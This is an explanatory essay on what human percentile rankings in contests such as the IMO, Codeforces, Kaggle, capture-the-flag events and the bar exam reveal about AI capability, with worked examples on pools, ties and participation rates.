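# What a human percentile ranking in an open contest tells us about AI capability

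## What does it mean to say an AI beat 90% of contestants?

A human percentile ranking compares an AI system with the people who entered the same contest. A system at the 90th percentile outscored 90% of them. AI developers have used such rankings for years to describe how well their models write programs, prove theorems, analyse data and break into computers. Contests suit this purpose because they provide many human scores for comparison, and because organisers usually write new problems for each one, so a model is less likely to succeed by recalling old answers. *FAIR* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models are changing programming competitions, calls a rating on the contest site Codeforces "the de facto gold standard" for programming.

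Most of these rankings come from open contests, which anyone, or anyone in a broad class, can choose to enter. The pool is the group of entrants used to calculate the rank. Pools and the effort behind each score differ greatly between mathematical olympiads, coding rounds, data-science competitions and hacking contests.

### Four contest formats

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best-known olympiad, is a yearly competition for school students under 20. It is not an open contest, since under its *Regulations* countries take part by invitation and each sends up to six contestants, whom it should pick through its own national olympiad. More than 110 countries now take part. On each of two consecutive days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems, writing full proofs without a calculator. Markers give each solution a whole number of points from 0 to 7,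 with credit for partial progress, so a perfect total is 42. About half the contestants win a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. Anyone who misses a medal but solves one problem completely gets an honourable mention.

Codeforces runs short online programming contests, called rounds, which people enter from home. The default rules, which the site's founder posted under the username MikeMirzayanov, give contestants two hours and five problems. Contestants submit programs, which count only if they produce the right output on a set of hidden tests within limits on time and memory. A 500-point problem loses two points of value every minute, and each earlier attempt at it deducts another 50. Contestants can also earn points by finding a test that breaks someone else's program. Organisers vary these rules and aim some rounds at a particular range of skill. For example,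 Codeforces (2024) announced a "Division 3" round for people with ratings up to 1600 and let stronger users enter only unofficially. The main result for an entrant is a change in rating, which comes with a coloured title somewhere between Newbie and Legendary Grandmaster.

Kaggle, a website that has hosted data-science contests since 2010, runs competitions that can last for months. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) traces its growth into a community where people also share code and datasets. The host of a competition publishes some data and a measure of success, and teams build models and upload their predictions. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI benchmark that grades AI agents on 75 past Kaggle competitions, puts the common limit at five uploads a day. Each upload receives a score on a public leaderboard. Because teams can fit their models too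 closely to the public score, the final ranking comes from a private leaderboard, which uses test data held back until the end. Only two submissions per team count towards that ranking, as Packt's *Developing Kaggle Notebooks* explains. The most important competitions can draw several thousand teams, and some offer large cash prizes. The AIMO Prize, a fund for AI systems that can do olympiad mathematics, ran a Kaggle competition from 1 April to 27 June 2024 with $253,952 for the top five teams. Many more teams receive medals than prize money.

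In a capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, teams solve computer-security puzzles, such as breaking a weak cipher or exploiting a flaw in a website. Teams earn points by submitting the flag, a string of text they should be able to find only by solving the puzzle. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency, counted 879 events between 2015 and 2020. More than 87% used this puzzle format, called Jeopardy. In the main alternative, attack-defence, teams fight for control of the same machines. The great majority of events were open to any team, and most ran online and lasted between one day and a few days. Some major events set no limit on team size. Many organisers make a puzzle worth more if fewer teams solve it, so a team's points depend partly on its rivals. Winners typically get gadgets, cash or an invitation to a more prestigious event, though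 the contest at the DEF CON security conference offers little money but enormous prestige.

### Rank, percentile, medal and rating

A rank is a place in the final order: 1st, 20th, 300th. A percentile turns that place into a share of the pool, and it is a simple fraction:

percentile = 100 × (entrants beaten) ÷ (entrants counted)

An entrant who beats 900 of 1,000 contestants is at the 90th percentile, or the top 10%. The number beaten depends on the entrant's performance and on who else competed, and whoever reports the result decides whom to count in the total.

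A percentile can depend heavily on who counts as a contestant. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports that the best AI team in one hacking contest finished in the top 5% of the 403 registered entrants (teams that signed up) but only the top 13% of the 158 active entrants (teams that solved at least one puzzle). Both figures are consistent with a finish of about 20th. Codeforces rankings are less ambiguous in this respect, because someone who registers but never submits a program does not count as having taken part, according to user comments beneath the rules that MikeMirzayanov posted.

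Ties cause a smaller problem. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) gives figures for the 2026 olympiad that imply 666 contestants, of whom 36 tied for 314th place at the bronze cutoff. A report based on that shared place would put each of them in the top 47%, or the 53rd percentile. But each beat only the 317 contestants below them, or 48% of the field, which is five percentage points lower.

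Each medal covers a range of ranks. At the 2026 olympiad, by Myers's count, 55 contestants won gold, 105 silver and 189 bronze, so a gold medallist was in about the top 8% and a bronze medallist could be just outside the top half. The IMO jury could not split a group of tied contestants, so it had to choose between awarding 313 medals and 349. It chose 349, although giving medals to more than half the contestants requires a two-thirds vote.

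Kaggle medals follow a different rule, and the share of teams that win one depends on how many compete. Under the thresholds that Chan and colleagues recorded in 2024, bronze extended to the top 40% in a competition with 100 to 249 teams, but only to the top 10% in one with 1,000 or more. Gold in a competition with 2,000 teams went to the first 14, or the top 0.7%. So a "gold medal" can mean beating about 92% of a field that national olympiads have already filtered, or more than 99% of a field that chose to sign up, and the medal's name alone isn't enough to tell which is harder.

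A rating is a number, estimated from many contests, that predicts who will finish ahead of whom. *Open Codeforces Rating System* (MikeMirzayanov, 2015) describes the Codeforces rating as a generalisation of Elo, the system used in chess, to contests with many participants, in which the gap between two people's ratings gives the chance that one finishes ahead of the other. A rating can also be converted into a percentile by counting the share of rated users who have a lower rating. Unlike a percentile from a single contest, this one compares a contestant with all rated users, including those who were absent from a given round.

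### AlphaCode's two percentiles

In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced AlphaCode, a system that writes programs to solve contest problems. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, reported two rankings for it. On average it placed in the top 54.3% of contestants within a round, which means it beat about 46% of them. Its estimated rating of 1238 put it in the top 28% of users who had entered at least one contest in the previous six months, ahead of about 72% of that group. Read separately, the two rankings give quite different pictures of the system.

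Li and colleagues tested AlphaCode on all ten Codeforces rounds held between 1 and 28 December 2021 that had more than 5,000 participants. For each problem, AlphaCode generated up to millions of candidate programs. It discarded the roughly 99% that failed the example tests in the problem statement, grouped the rest by how they behaved, and submitted at most ten. The Codeforces judging system then marked the submissions. AlphaCode did not compete live, so the researchers simulated its rank by working out where its score would have fallen in the human standings. Its results ranged from the top 20.9% in its best round to the top 73.9% in its worst.

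Both headline figures can be correct because the list of active users counts each person once, however many rounds they enter, while keen contestants appear in the standings more often. Suppose that 1,000 users competed at least once in six months, and that 280 of them were stronger than AlphaCode and 720 weaker, which puts AlphaCode in the top 28%. If each stronger user entered six rounds in every ten and each weaker user only two, an average round would contain 168 stronger entrants and 144 weaker ones, so about 54% of entrants would finish ahead of AlphaCode.

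The attendance rates in that example are invented, though any pair in a ratio of three to one would give the same answer. The calculation is also crude, since it assumes that people always finish in order of rating. But Li and colleagues also hypothesise, without giving attendance figures, that higher-rated competitors compete more regularly. This seems likely, as a threefold difference in attendance between committed and casual users would not be surprising.

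Which figure to quote depends on the question. The top 54% estimates how AlphaCode would have fared in a typical large round that month, while the top 28% compares it with everyone who had competed recently, however rarely. Neither figure compares AlphaCode with programmers in general, because, as Li and colleagues point out, people who try such contests are a small and self-selected group. Even within that group, a high percentile can correspond to a low rank. A rating of 1238 was higher than those of 72% of active users, but in the list of ranks that Pan and colleagues give, it falls under "Pupil", the second-lowest of ten tiers.

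The simulated places also depend on an assumption about how fast AlphaCode worked. Codeforces scoring rewards speed, and AlphaCode's speed depended on how many processors its owners chose to use. Its average place would have been the top 48.4% with the smallest possible time penalties and the top 77.2% with the largest. The reported 54.3% used an estimate in between. When the researchers repeated the runs without the limit of ten submissions per problem, the average place improved to the top 48.8%, but AlphaCode made almost 29 submissions for each problem it solved. The contest rules allow this, though few people would make that many.

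In 2022, AlphaCode was, to its makers' knowledge, the first computer system to be competitive with human entrants in programming contests. AI agents have since moved much closer to the top of the standings. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), one agent's score would have taken second place on the human scoreboard of a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest. Newer rankings like this one are still calculated the same way, relative to a pool of contestants.

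### What moves the figure when the AI stays the same

An AI's percentile can change with the human entrants, even if the AI stays the same. If a university course sends a thousand beginners into a contest, everyone who was already ahead of them gains in percentile. Effort also matters, since a Kaggle team that uploads one quick attempt counts as one entrant, just like a team that works for three months. People who drop out before their ability has shown in the standings are either ranked at the bottom or excluded, depending on the counting rule. The spread of skill matters too, because a small gain in score overtakes many entrants when they are closely matched but may overtake nobody when they are far apart. The AI may also have worked under different conditions from the humans. For example, Chan and colleagues' agents attempted old Kaggle competitions with newer technology than many of the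 original teams had.

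## Who enters, and how does that move the percentile?

The people who enter an open contest are usually better at the task than those who stay away, so an AI that ranks in the middle of a strong field may be better than nearly everyone in the wider population. If the field is weak, even an AI near the top may be unremarkable.

It is easy to convert one percentile into the other if the pool consists of exactly the best people in the population. Let s be the share of the population in the pool, and let p be the AI's percentile in the pool, written as a fraction. A share 1 − p of the pool beat the AI, and those people make up s(1 − p) of the population. So:

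population percentile = 1 − s(1 − p)

Suppose a contest attracts exactly the top 1% of programmers, and an AI finishes in the middle. The AI is ahead of half the entrants and the 99% of programmers who didn't enter, which puts it at the 99.5th percentile of all programmers (1 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995).

The formula is correct only if nobody outside the pool would have done better than the AI, which is rarely close to true in real contests. Strong programmers skip contests because they are busy, dislike working against a clock or have never heard of the website. The formula counts all of them as weaker than the AI, so it makes the AI look better than it is. It also can't correct for a pool that is weaker than the population, because s is never more than 1 and so the formula can never lower a percentile.

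### Counting strong people who did not enter

A better estimate starts from k, the number of people who finished above the AI. If a share q of the people strong enough to beat the AI entered and tried seriously (the participation rate), then about k/q people could beat it.

If an AI finishes 20th, roughly where the best AI team came in the hacking contest with 403 registered entrants, then k is 19. If 2% of the people who could beat the AI took part, there are about 19 ÷ 0.02 = 950 such people. If 20% took part, there are about 95. In a population of a million, the same 20th place would put the AI in about the top 0.1% in the first case and the top 0.01% in the second.

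The number of people who finished below the AI does not appear in this estimate, so an influx of beginners would not change it. The selection formula is the special case where q is 100%. With n people in the pool and M in the population, s is n/M and 1 − p is k/n, so s(1 − p) is k/M, which counts only the k people who entered and finished above the AI. Replacing k with k/q gives a population percentile of 1 − k/(qM).

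Chance also affects k, but it changes the estimate much less than uncertainty about q does. If 95 people could beat the AI and each independently has a 20% chance of entering, k will usually fall between 15 and 23, which gives estimates between 75 and 115 people. Assuming that q is 2% instead of 20% would make the estimate ten times larger.

The estimate k/q breaks down when an AI wins, because k is then 0 and the estimate is 0 whatever the participation rate. First place in a contest that few strong people enter is weak evidence that nobody is better. If 34 people could have beaten the AI and each had a 2% chance of entering, there is about a 50% chance that none of them did. With 148 such people, there is still about a 5% chance that none entered.

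Anyone can read k off the scoreboard, but q depends on people who have no score. The relevant q is the rate for people at the AI's level, which can differ greatly from the rate for everyone, as it did in the worked example for AlphaCode.

A site such as Codeforces can count how many of its highly rated users entered a round. This gives q among its own users but leaves out strong programmers who never joined the site. Comparing two contests helps a little. If 10 of the 50 best finishers in one contest also entered another, the second had a participation rate of 20% among that group. But people who enter one contest are more likely than others to enter the next, so this method probably overestimates q and underestimates how many people could beat the AI. The rate will also vary with the prize, date and length of the contest. Some strong entrants give up after an hour, so even a complete list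 of entrants would not show how many tried seriously.

### Four percentiles for one bar exam score

When OpenAI launched its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers in the United States, with "a score around the top 10% of test takers". The bar exam's pools of test takers are unusually well documented, so it is a good case for checking how much the choice of pool changes a percentile, even though the exam is not an open contest.

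*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) compares the score OpenAI reported, 298 out of 400, with the scores of different groups. Half the exam's marks come from multiple-choice questions and half from essays.

| Pool | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
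| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI did not say how it calculated its figure. The figure matches an Illinois chart for the February 2019 exam, which put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 takers were repeating it. As a result, the median score is much lower in February, at about 264 compared with 282 in July.

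About 23% of July takers nationally are repeating the exam too, so Martínez also estimated percentiles for first-time takers alone. No official table exists for them. Martínez assumed that their scores follow a bell curve, took its centre from national data and worked out its width from the pass rate in New York. On this curve 31% of first-time takers score below 270, the most common pass mark. Removing them leaves those who passed, and among that group GPT-4 was slightly below the middle. (The paper's abstract gives 48th instead of 45th, but in its tables 48th belongs to a score of 300.)

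We can check the selection formula against these numbers. Those who passed are the top 69% of first-time takers, so s is 0.69. GPT-4's 45th percentile among them becomes 1 − 0.69 × 0.55 = 0.62, which matches the 62nd percentile that Martínez found for all first-time takers. The formula works here because everyone outside the pool scored below 270, and so below GPT-4. It would be badly wrong for the February pool, which was full of people who had already failed the exam. It could only raise GPT-4's 90th percentile, but the correct adjustment lowers it to the 62nd.

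The essay percentiles are less reliable than the others. The researchers who ran the simulated exam marked GPT-4's essays themselves, without the official marking guide or the examiners' training, so the essay score is uncertain. To estimate the 15th percentile, Martínez also had to assume that everyone who scored below 135 on the essays failed the whole exam, although some of them will have passed because of good multiple-choice answers. Still, it seems safe to conclude that GPT-4 ranked far below its headline percentile on the essays, and below most people who become lawyers.

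Martínez's choice of prompt also affected GPT-4's percentile. On the multiple-choice half, GPT-4 scored at about the 64th percentile of first-time takers with a bare instruction and the 87th with worked examples and a carefully written prompt. That difference of about 23 points is large, but smaller than the 45-point difference between ranking the same answers against February takers and ranking them against those who passed.

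### o1-ioi's 98th and 49th percentiles

The bar exam lets us compare one score against four pools. More often, an AI takes two different tests against two different pools, as OpenAI's o1-ioi did, and the effect of the pool is harder to isolate. OpenAI built this system in 2024 by training its o1 model further on programming problems and adding a procedure for choosing among thousands of candidate programs. OpenAI's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a simulated Codeforces rating of 2214 for it, at the 98th percentile. The same system competed live at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main programming olympiad for school students, and came at the 49th percentile.

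The pool at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is far more selective, since countries send only small teams of their best students. According to IOI statistics, 362 contestants from 91 delegations took part in 2024. o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, four short of a bronze medal.

Many IOI contestants also use Codeforces, so we can compare the two pools directly. Arpa, a Codeforces user, matched the 2024 IOI results with the contestants' Codeforces ratings. The median rating was 2469 for gold medallists, 2274 for silver and 2082 for bronze. Place and rating were closely related, with a correlation of −0.83 (negative because the best place is the lowest number).

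For comparison, *CodeElo* (2025), a benchmark that estimates Codeforces ratings for language models, lists the rating at each percentile of human users in November 2024. The 98th percentile was 2019 and the 99th was 2157. So the median bronze medallist, who finished well below the top of the IOI, was ahead of more than 98% of Codeforces users. (By this list o1-ioi would be above the 99th percentile, not at the 98th. OpenAI compared it with active participants only, which probably explains the difference.)

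Arpa's figures also give a rough estimate of where a person with o1-ioi's rating would have finished. Silver medals went to places 35 to 96 and bronze to places 97 to 189, so the median silver medallist was at about place 65 and the median bronze medallist at about 143. A rating of 2214 lies between the median ratings of the two groups, nearer to silver. Linear interpolation between the two medians gives about 89th place out of 362, or the 75th percentile.

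On this estimate, the stronger pool explains the fall from the 98th percentile to about the 75th, roughly half the gap. The true share may be larger, because some IOI contestants have entered few Codeforces rounds and their ratings may understate their ability. One commenter on Arpa's post suggested adding about 100 points to the gold medallists' median for this reason. Adding 100 to the silver and bronze medians as well would put a person rated 2214 at about place 130, or the 64th percentile, and the pool would then explain about two-thirds of the gap.

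The rest must come from differences between the tests, or from luck. The Codeforces rating came from simulated participation in past contests, for which OpenAI had to estimate how quickly a model would have worked. At the IOI, o1-ioi faced the contest's real time limit and was allowed 50 submissions per problem. Without the submission limit, it would have reached a gold-medal score. Speed also matters less at the IOI, which gives contestants five hours a day and awards points for partial solutions.

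Luck could account for much of the remaining gap. The IOI has only six problems, each worth 100 points. Another 77 points, less than the value of one problem, would have given o1-ioi a silver medal and a place at about the 73rd percentile. A single olympiad is too small a sample to show whether o1-ioi was really worse at olympiad problems than a person with the same Codeforces rating.

A percentile based on more contests is steadier. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 403 problems from 72 contests in 14 informatics olympiads and put OpenAI's GPT-5 at about the 82nd percentile of the human contestants. By then the earlier figure, the 49th percentile, was already out of date. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's system reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics under the same time and submission limits as the students. Only 28 of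 the 330 contestants won gold that year.

### Entrants, practitioners or all adults?

Which percentile is most useful depends on the question. To judge whether an AI would win a contest, we should compare it with the entrants. To judge whether it could do a lawyer's work, we should compare it with lawyers, so the most relevant of Martínez's four groups is the people who passed the bar exam, though passing an exam is only part of being a good lawyer. To judge whether a skill is now widely available, we should compare the AI with all adults, most of whom have never tried to write a program or a legal brief. For some questions, a number of people is more useful than a percentile. If an AI can break into a certain kind of computer system, a government may want to know whether 95 people or 950 could already do that.

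*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, is the best-known attempt to define AI progress by human percentiles. It compares AI systems with skilled adults on a scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as capable as a human at most tasks. An "Emerging" system is about as good at a task as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and an "Exceptional" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A general system gets one of these labels only if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks.

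The reference group is a sample of adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, for example, Morris and colleagues would compare an AI only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. This avoids giving a system credit for beating people who can't do the task. But it leaves a lot of room for judgement about who counts as skilled, and the label can depend on that choice. o1-ioi was Expert at contest programming in 2024 if skilled programmers are active Codeforces users, but it narrowly missed Competent if they are IOI contestants. GPT-4's bar exam score was Expert among February takers, Competent among first-time takers and not quite Competent among those who passed.

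Morris and colleagues do not apply the standard consistently. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. This compares the system with the general public, most of whom are not skilled at drawing. Beating most of the public is much easier than beating 90% of those who can draw.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several definitions of AGI, also criticizes the scale. It objects that the paper that proposed the scale ties levels to human percentiles without settling how one maps onto the other, and describes what a test should look like without supplying one. It adds that only that paper's authors assign levels to systems, and that some of them work for a company that builds them. The first two objections seem right to me as points about measurement, because nobody can check whether a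 system reaches the "90th percentile of skilled adults" until someone names the tasks and recruits the people.

Google DeepMind has since proposed a different reference group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing AI systems on ten broad mental abilities, such as memory, reasoning and attention, and comparing each system with a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The adults would work on the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a similar standard, the "well-educated adult". Both groups are much broader than the entrants to a programming contest, or than practising lawyers.

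A recruited sample largely solves the problem of the unknown participation rate. The researchers decide whom to invite, so strong people are no more or less likely to take part than weak ones, provided that those invited agree and make an effort. But a random sample contains very few people who are exceptionally good at any one thing. Suppose an AI beats all 1,000 adults in such a sample. If 0.3% of all adults were better than the AI, which is 300,000 people in a country with 100 million adults, there would still be a 5% chance that the sample included none of them. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that even a 99th-percentile result on all ten abilities would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability. An olympiad or a high-level coding round attracts many of the best people, but nobody knows how many others did not enter.

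## What does an olympiad medal say about an AI's mathematical ability?

Students qualify for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) through several rounds of national contests, so its contestants are much more selected than those in an open contest. But the earliest rounds are nearly open, and AI developers have quoted percentiles from those too.

### From a school test to a team of six

In the United States, the path starts with the AMC 10 and the AMC 12, two multiple-choice tests that the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs for students up to tenth and twelfth grade. Each has 25 questions and lasts 75 minutes, and tens of thousands of students take each one. Traditionally, about the top 2.5% on the AMC 10 and the top 5% on the AMC 12, several thousand students in all, go on to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 15 harder questions with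 whole-number answers. According to the MAA's *Youth Program Awards Winners*, the next round is an invitation-only contest with full proofs, either the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) or a junior version of it. About 250 to 300 students take the USAMO each year, and six make the national team.

Those six are usually very good and very experienced. In 2026 the American team came second of 117 teams, with four golds, a silver and a bronze, as the MAA reported in *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). One of its two perfect scorers, Alexander Wang, was competing for the fourth time.

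But every country can send at most six students, whatever its size. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* for 2026 lists the American team with 207 points and the 57th-place team, about halfway down the table, with 94. Some Americans who narrowly missed selection would almost certainly have beaten many of the students who took part. The contestants are therefore not the 666 best teenage mathematicians in the world, and the selection formula, which requires everyone outside the pool to be weaker than the AI, doesn't strictly apply.

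### GPT-4 did better on the harder paper

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes results from the first contests on the path to the olympiad. GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, at the 6th to 12th percentile. Surprisingly, it did better on the AMC 12, which covers more mathematics and draws older students, scoring 60 out of 150, at the 45th to 66th percentile.

GPT-4 ranked higher on the AMC 12 because it got more questions right, and the difference between the pools can't explain the higher rank. The older model GPT-3.5 scored 30 on the AMC 12, which the same report puts at the 4th to 8th percentile. A score of 30 therefore ranked slightly lower in the AMC 12 pool than in the AMC 10 pool, as one would expect if the older students are stronger.

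A correct answer earns six points, so GPT-4's scores of 30 and 60 correspond to five and ten correct answers if it answered every question. Random guessing on 25 questions with five options each would get five right on average. Because each blank earns 1.5 points, a student who left the whole AMC 10 blank would have scored 37.5, more than GPT-4's 30.

Chance could easily account for most of the oddity. If GPT-4 had a 30% chance of answering each question correctly on both the AMC 10 and the AMC 12, its two results would still differ by five or more correct answers about one time in six. (This treats the exams as independent, although they normally share some questions.) A version of GPT-4 that could not read images got six right on the AMC 10 and eight on the AMC 12, a much smaller gap.

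The percentiles exaggerate the gap because so many students score between 30 and 60 that five more correct answers move a contestant past a large part of the field. They are also rough. OpenAI warned that it had extrapolated them because nobody had yet published the human results for those exams, and the range for the AMC 12 score alone is 21 percentile points wide. I think the two results show only that GPT-4 was poor at contest mathematics in early 2023. Two years later its successors were reaching gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

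### How many people a gold medal beats

If half the contestants win medals and the medals are in the ratio 1:2:3, gold goes to one contestant in twelve, or 8.3%. The actual share depends on where the ties fall. According to the IMO's *Results* table, the share since 2000 has ranged from 6.8% in 2015 to 11.4% in 2025, when 72 of 630 contestants won gold. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced its gold-level score that July, it said gold goes to approximately 8% of contestants, which is the usual share but too low for 2025.

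The score needed for gold varies much more, because it depends on how hard the six problems turn out to be. It was 42 out of 42 in 1987, 24 in 2021 and 35 in 2025.

Scores bunch together because contestants tend either to solve a problem almost completely or to get very little for it. The bunching was extreme in 2025. According to the IMO's score tables, everyone with 35 points, the score for solving five problems perfectly, shared 27th place. Gold went to the first 72 contestants, so 46 must have scored exactly 35. Only 18 scored 32, 33 or 34. The jury had to choose between 26 gold medals and 72, when a sixth of the medals would have been about 54.

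We can work out how many people each score beat in 2025 from these ranks and the medal counts:

| Score | Places shared | Contestants beaten | Percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 | 148th to 176th | 454 | 72nd |
| 31 | 91st to 99th | 531 | 84th |
| 35 | 27th to 72nd | 558 | 89th |
| 42 | 1st to 5th | 625 | 99th |

A contestant who solved four problems perfectly and scored nothing on the others would have moved from 148th place to 27th by solving one more. A contestant on 35 marks, the cutoff for gold, who lost one mark for a gap in a proof would have dropped to silver and to 72nd place at best.

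Because so many people tied, the percentile depends more than usual on how ties are counted. The IMO's website lists 35 points at 95.9% because it includes the other 45 people with that score. Counting only people who scored lower gives 88.6%.

### The gold scores of 2025

Google's and OpenAI's systems both scored 35 that year, the first time AI systems had reached the gold threshold, as Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025) reported. The olympiad's own graders marked Google's proofs, and Dawn reported that the IMO president had confirmed the score. OpenAI had former medallists mark its proofs. Both systems got full marks on the first five problems and nothing on the sixth. Three of the six British contestants had exactly the same marks, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025).

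So each system beat 558 contestants, tied with 46 and finished behind 26. Compare this with the previous year, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28, one point short of gold. From the 2024 ranks, that score beat 534 of 609 contestants, tied with 17 and finished behind 58. In percentiles, the silver of 2024 was at 87.7 and the gold of 2025 at 88.6. The share of contestants ahead of the AI did fall by more than half, from 9.5% to 4.1%, but the change of medal makes the improvement in rank look more dramatic than it was. (The 2025 systems were also far faster. The 2024 one took up to three days on a problem.)

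The ranks depend on the sixth problem, which was much harder than the rest. Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, notes that only six of the 630 contestants solved it completely. About nine in ten scored nothing on it. A system slightly too weak to solve it would have tied with one that was nowhere near solving it.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the AI systems' gold medals were mainly evidence of reliability, because the systems had one submission per problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap. It cites Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, who rated the difficulty of the five easier problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50. An olympiad normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but in 2025 none was rated between 25 and 50, where the new systems' limit might have been. Google had already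 announced in May that a model had solved a USAMO problem rated 30, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 olympiad.

I find this mostly convincing, though reliability was a bigger advance than it may sound. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on newly released contests, found that publicly available models scored below 40% on the same six problems. That is less than 17 points, when bronze required 19 and a score of 18 ranked 322nd. Yet *MathArena* also found that the leading public models outperformed the top 1% of human participants across the contests it covered. These models were very good at finding right answers, but graders gave their proofs too few points to reach the middle of the IMO field.

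Part of that weakness came from how people ran the models. A program by Huang and Yang reached the gold threshold on the 2025 problems by making publicly available models check and revise their own proofs, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026).

### Perfect scores in 2026

By the following July, several systems had solved every problem. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores of 42 after submitting their systems' proofs to the organisers for grading. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks.

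Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 5 separately, without tools, and had it write four solutions to each problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that a panel of three other AI models accepted all 24 and that human experts, who checked one solution per problem, gave each of those full marks. NVIDIA entered a system that used only openly available models. Moshkov and colleagues, who built it, report an official score of 30, one point above the gold cutoff.

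The widest comparison is *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, by the software company Cline. Cline ran eight models on the 2026 problems and had AI graders mark the proofs without knowing which model wrote them. It kept each model's best attempt at each problem, which inflates the scores. Some of the results are below.

| System | Score | Graders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei's Celia | 42 | IMO |
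| Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42 | AI panel, with human checks |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 | IMO |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Cline) | 42 | AI |
| Claude Fable 5 (Cline) | 41 | AI |
| Kimi K3 (Cline) | 35 | AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (Cline) | 30 | AI |
| GLM 5.2 (Cline) | 21 | AI |
| Qwen 3.6 35B (Cline) | 16 | AI |

The contest still separates weaker models from stronger ones. Qwen's 16 equals the median human score, and GLM's 21 would have taken 205th place. Two of the scores of 30 are less certain than they look. NVIDIA's system solved four problems, for 28 points, and reached gold with one point of partial credit on each of the other two. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved only three, and AI graders gave it the other nine points as partial credit. AI graders overestimated the NVIDIA system's total by about two points, all on the two problems it had failed to solve. If they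 overestimated DeepSeek's total by as much, its correct score would be below gold.

The contest no longer separates the top models. In Cline's run, GPT-5.6 Sol scored one mark more than Claude Fable 5. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), which tested five models under several harnesses (the software that prompts a model and manages its work), found the opposite order. Fable 5 completed the contest in both of the agent harnesses compared, while GPT-5.6 Sol dropped marks in at least one. Because the gap is so small and changes direction between tests, it is not evidence that either model is better.

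The choice of harness matters more than most differences between models. GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points in its developer's own coding agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn's, enough to move it from a bronze to a gold and up at least 150 places in the human standings. Kimi K3 scored 35 with Cline, but an investor who tried the problems on four leading models said in a LinkedIn post, reported by AFP, that it scored all 42 points. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), which puts models through repeated rounds of solving and reviewing, also had Kimi K3 solve all six problems, as formal proofs for a computer to check.

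A perfect score ties a system with seven teenage contestants and puts it ahead of the other 659, at the 98.9th percentile, and no further improvement in the system can raise that ranking. Harder tests still show differences between systems. The workflow in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* raised GPT-5.6's score from 112 to 251 out of 304 on Lean-Eval, a set of formal proof problems, although a GPT-5.6 model had already got full marks at the IMO with Cline's simpler set-up. On a set of 49 questions from recent research papers, Anthropic reports 91% for Opus 5, 87% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first two differ by only about two questions, so their order is uncertain.

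### The teenagers who are not in the standings

Of the 630 contestants in 2025, 69 were female. Some of the reasons arise years earlier, in the AMC. In *Dynamics of the Gender Gap in High Math Achievement* (2018), the economists Glenn Ellison and Ashley Swanson followed students through successive AMC papers and found a gender gap among high scorers by ninth grade that widened every year. The largest cause was that fewer girls made the big improvements needed to climb the rankings. Dropout also contributed, because girls who just missed the score for the next round were more likely than boys who just missed it to stop entering in later years.

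Comparing students just above and just below a cutoff is useful because they have nearly the same ability. If those below it are more likely to quit, disappointment is probably the reason. The comparison also means that some students who leave the contests are nearly as good as those who stay.

School matters too. In an earlier paper, *Do Schools Matter for High Math Achievement?* (2016), Ellison and Swanson found that a small number of American schools produce far more high AMC scorers than other schools with similar students. Talent is probably not that concentrated, which suggests that many students elsewhere could have done as well with the same teaching and encouragement.

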